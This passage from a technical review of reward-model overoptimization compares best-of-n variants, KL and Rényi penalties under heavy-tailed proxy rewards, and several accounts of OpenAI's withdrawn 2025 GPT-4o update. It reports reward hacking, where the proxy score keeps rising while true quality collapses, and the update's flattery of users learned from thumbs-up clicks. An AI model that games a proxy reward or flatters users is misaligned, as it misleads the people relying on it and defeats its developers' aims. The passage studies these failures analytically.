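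Hsu and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n, pessimism and an adaptive method on two sets of mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. They combined three language models with four reward models and increased the number of samples, n, up to 1,024. As n grew, accuracy under ordinary and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell. Accuracy under pessimism did not fall, but it stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than pessimism and did not decline later. The same pattern appeared in a gold-reward experiment on general instructions.

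That experiment also estimated κ for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found values ranging from very small to large. A measurement of a reward model's tail averaged over prompts may therefore describe few individual prompts well.

Like every test that uses only scores, the method cannot distinguish answers that crowd near the top because the question is easy and most are right from answers that do so because the reward model overrates a common mistake. Caution helps only in the second case, but κ is the same in both. Gui and colleagues found that a different score-only measure predicted failures poorly, but they lacked the data for a controlled comparison with *Best-of-Tails*. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that their formula for k is a rule of thumb.

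### Rényi penalties under artificially heavy tails

If existing reward models have light tails, an experiment on heavy tails has to create them. Zhang and colleagues, who derived the limits on proxy gains under a Rényi penalty, did so in a 2026 experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the gold model had 1.7 billion.

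Before training, the researchers raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. The order of the answers stays the same, but rare high scores dominate the average reward.

They then compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, all with β = 1. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and checked the gold score on 128 other prompts every 10 steps. With heavy-tailed scores and a KL penalty, the proxy generally kept rising while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Under the Rényi penalties, the gold score usually rose and levelled off. They saw the same difference when they added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores instead of raising them to a power.

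This agrees with the theorems, in which the KL penalty for making rare outputs common is too small. It also shows that the weight of the tail can matter even when the order of the answers stays the same. The same transformation would have had no effect on best-of-n, which depends only on that order. A developer therefore cannot apply a finding about tails from one method to the other.

However, the comparison is not quite fair to the KL penalty. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence and grows with its order, so the same β gives a stronger penalty at higher orders. This alone may explain some of the stability, and the natural control would be a KL penalty with a larger β. Raising scores to a power also changes their overall spread, so the runs differ in more than the weight of the tail. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test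 and do not claim that the original rewards were heavy-tailed.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A deployed system provides a more realistic proxy than any of these experiments, but much less information. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, which it had trained partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Several formal accounts fit what happened:

| Account | How training could have produced the flattery | Data that would test it |
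|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed error | A few flattering answers got enormous scores | Scores of many answers from the earlier model |
| Error that depends on V | Worse answers were also the most overrated | Reliable ratings of quality beside the scores |
| Left-out attribute | The reward gave too little weight to honesty, so training traded it for approval | Ratings of honesty at several stages of training |
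| Geometry of policies | Training first replaced poor answers, then replaced helpful ones with flattering ones | The share of each kind of answer during training |

OpenAI published none of these data. Its description covers one model before the update and one after it, so it includes at most two levels of optimization pressure. The formal accounts differ in the shape of the curve between and beyond those two points, and in whether V ends at the baseline or below it. Nobody measured V at either point, and the two models differ in more than optimization pressure.

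The account in which a policy changes only a very small share of its answers could still be true, even though people noticed the flattery within days. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even a fault in one answer in a thousand would have reached many of them quickly. To tell the accounts apart, OpenAI would have had to train several versions that differed only in the weight on the clicks, and have careful judges rate each version's answers.
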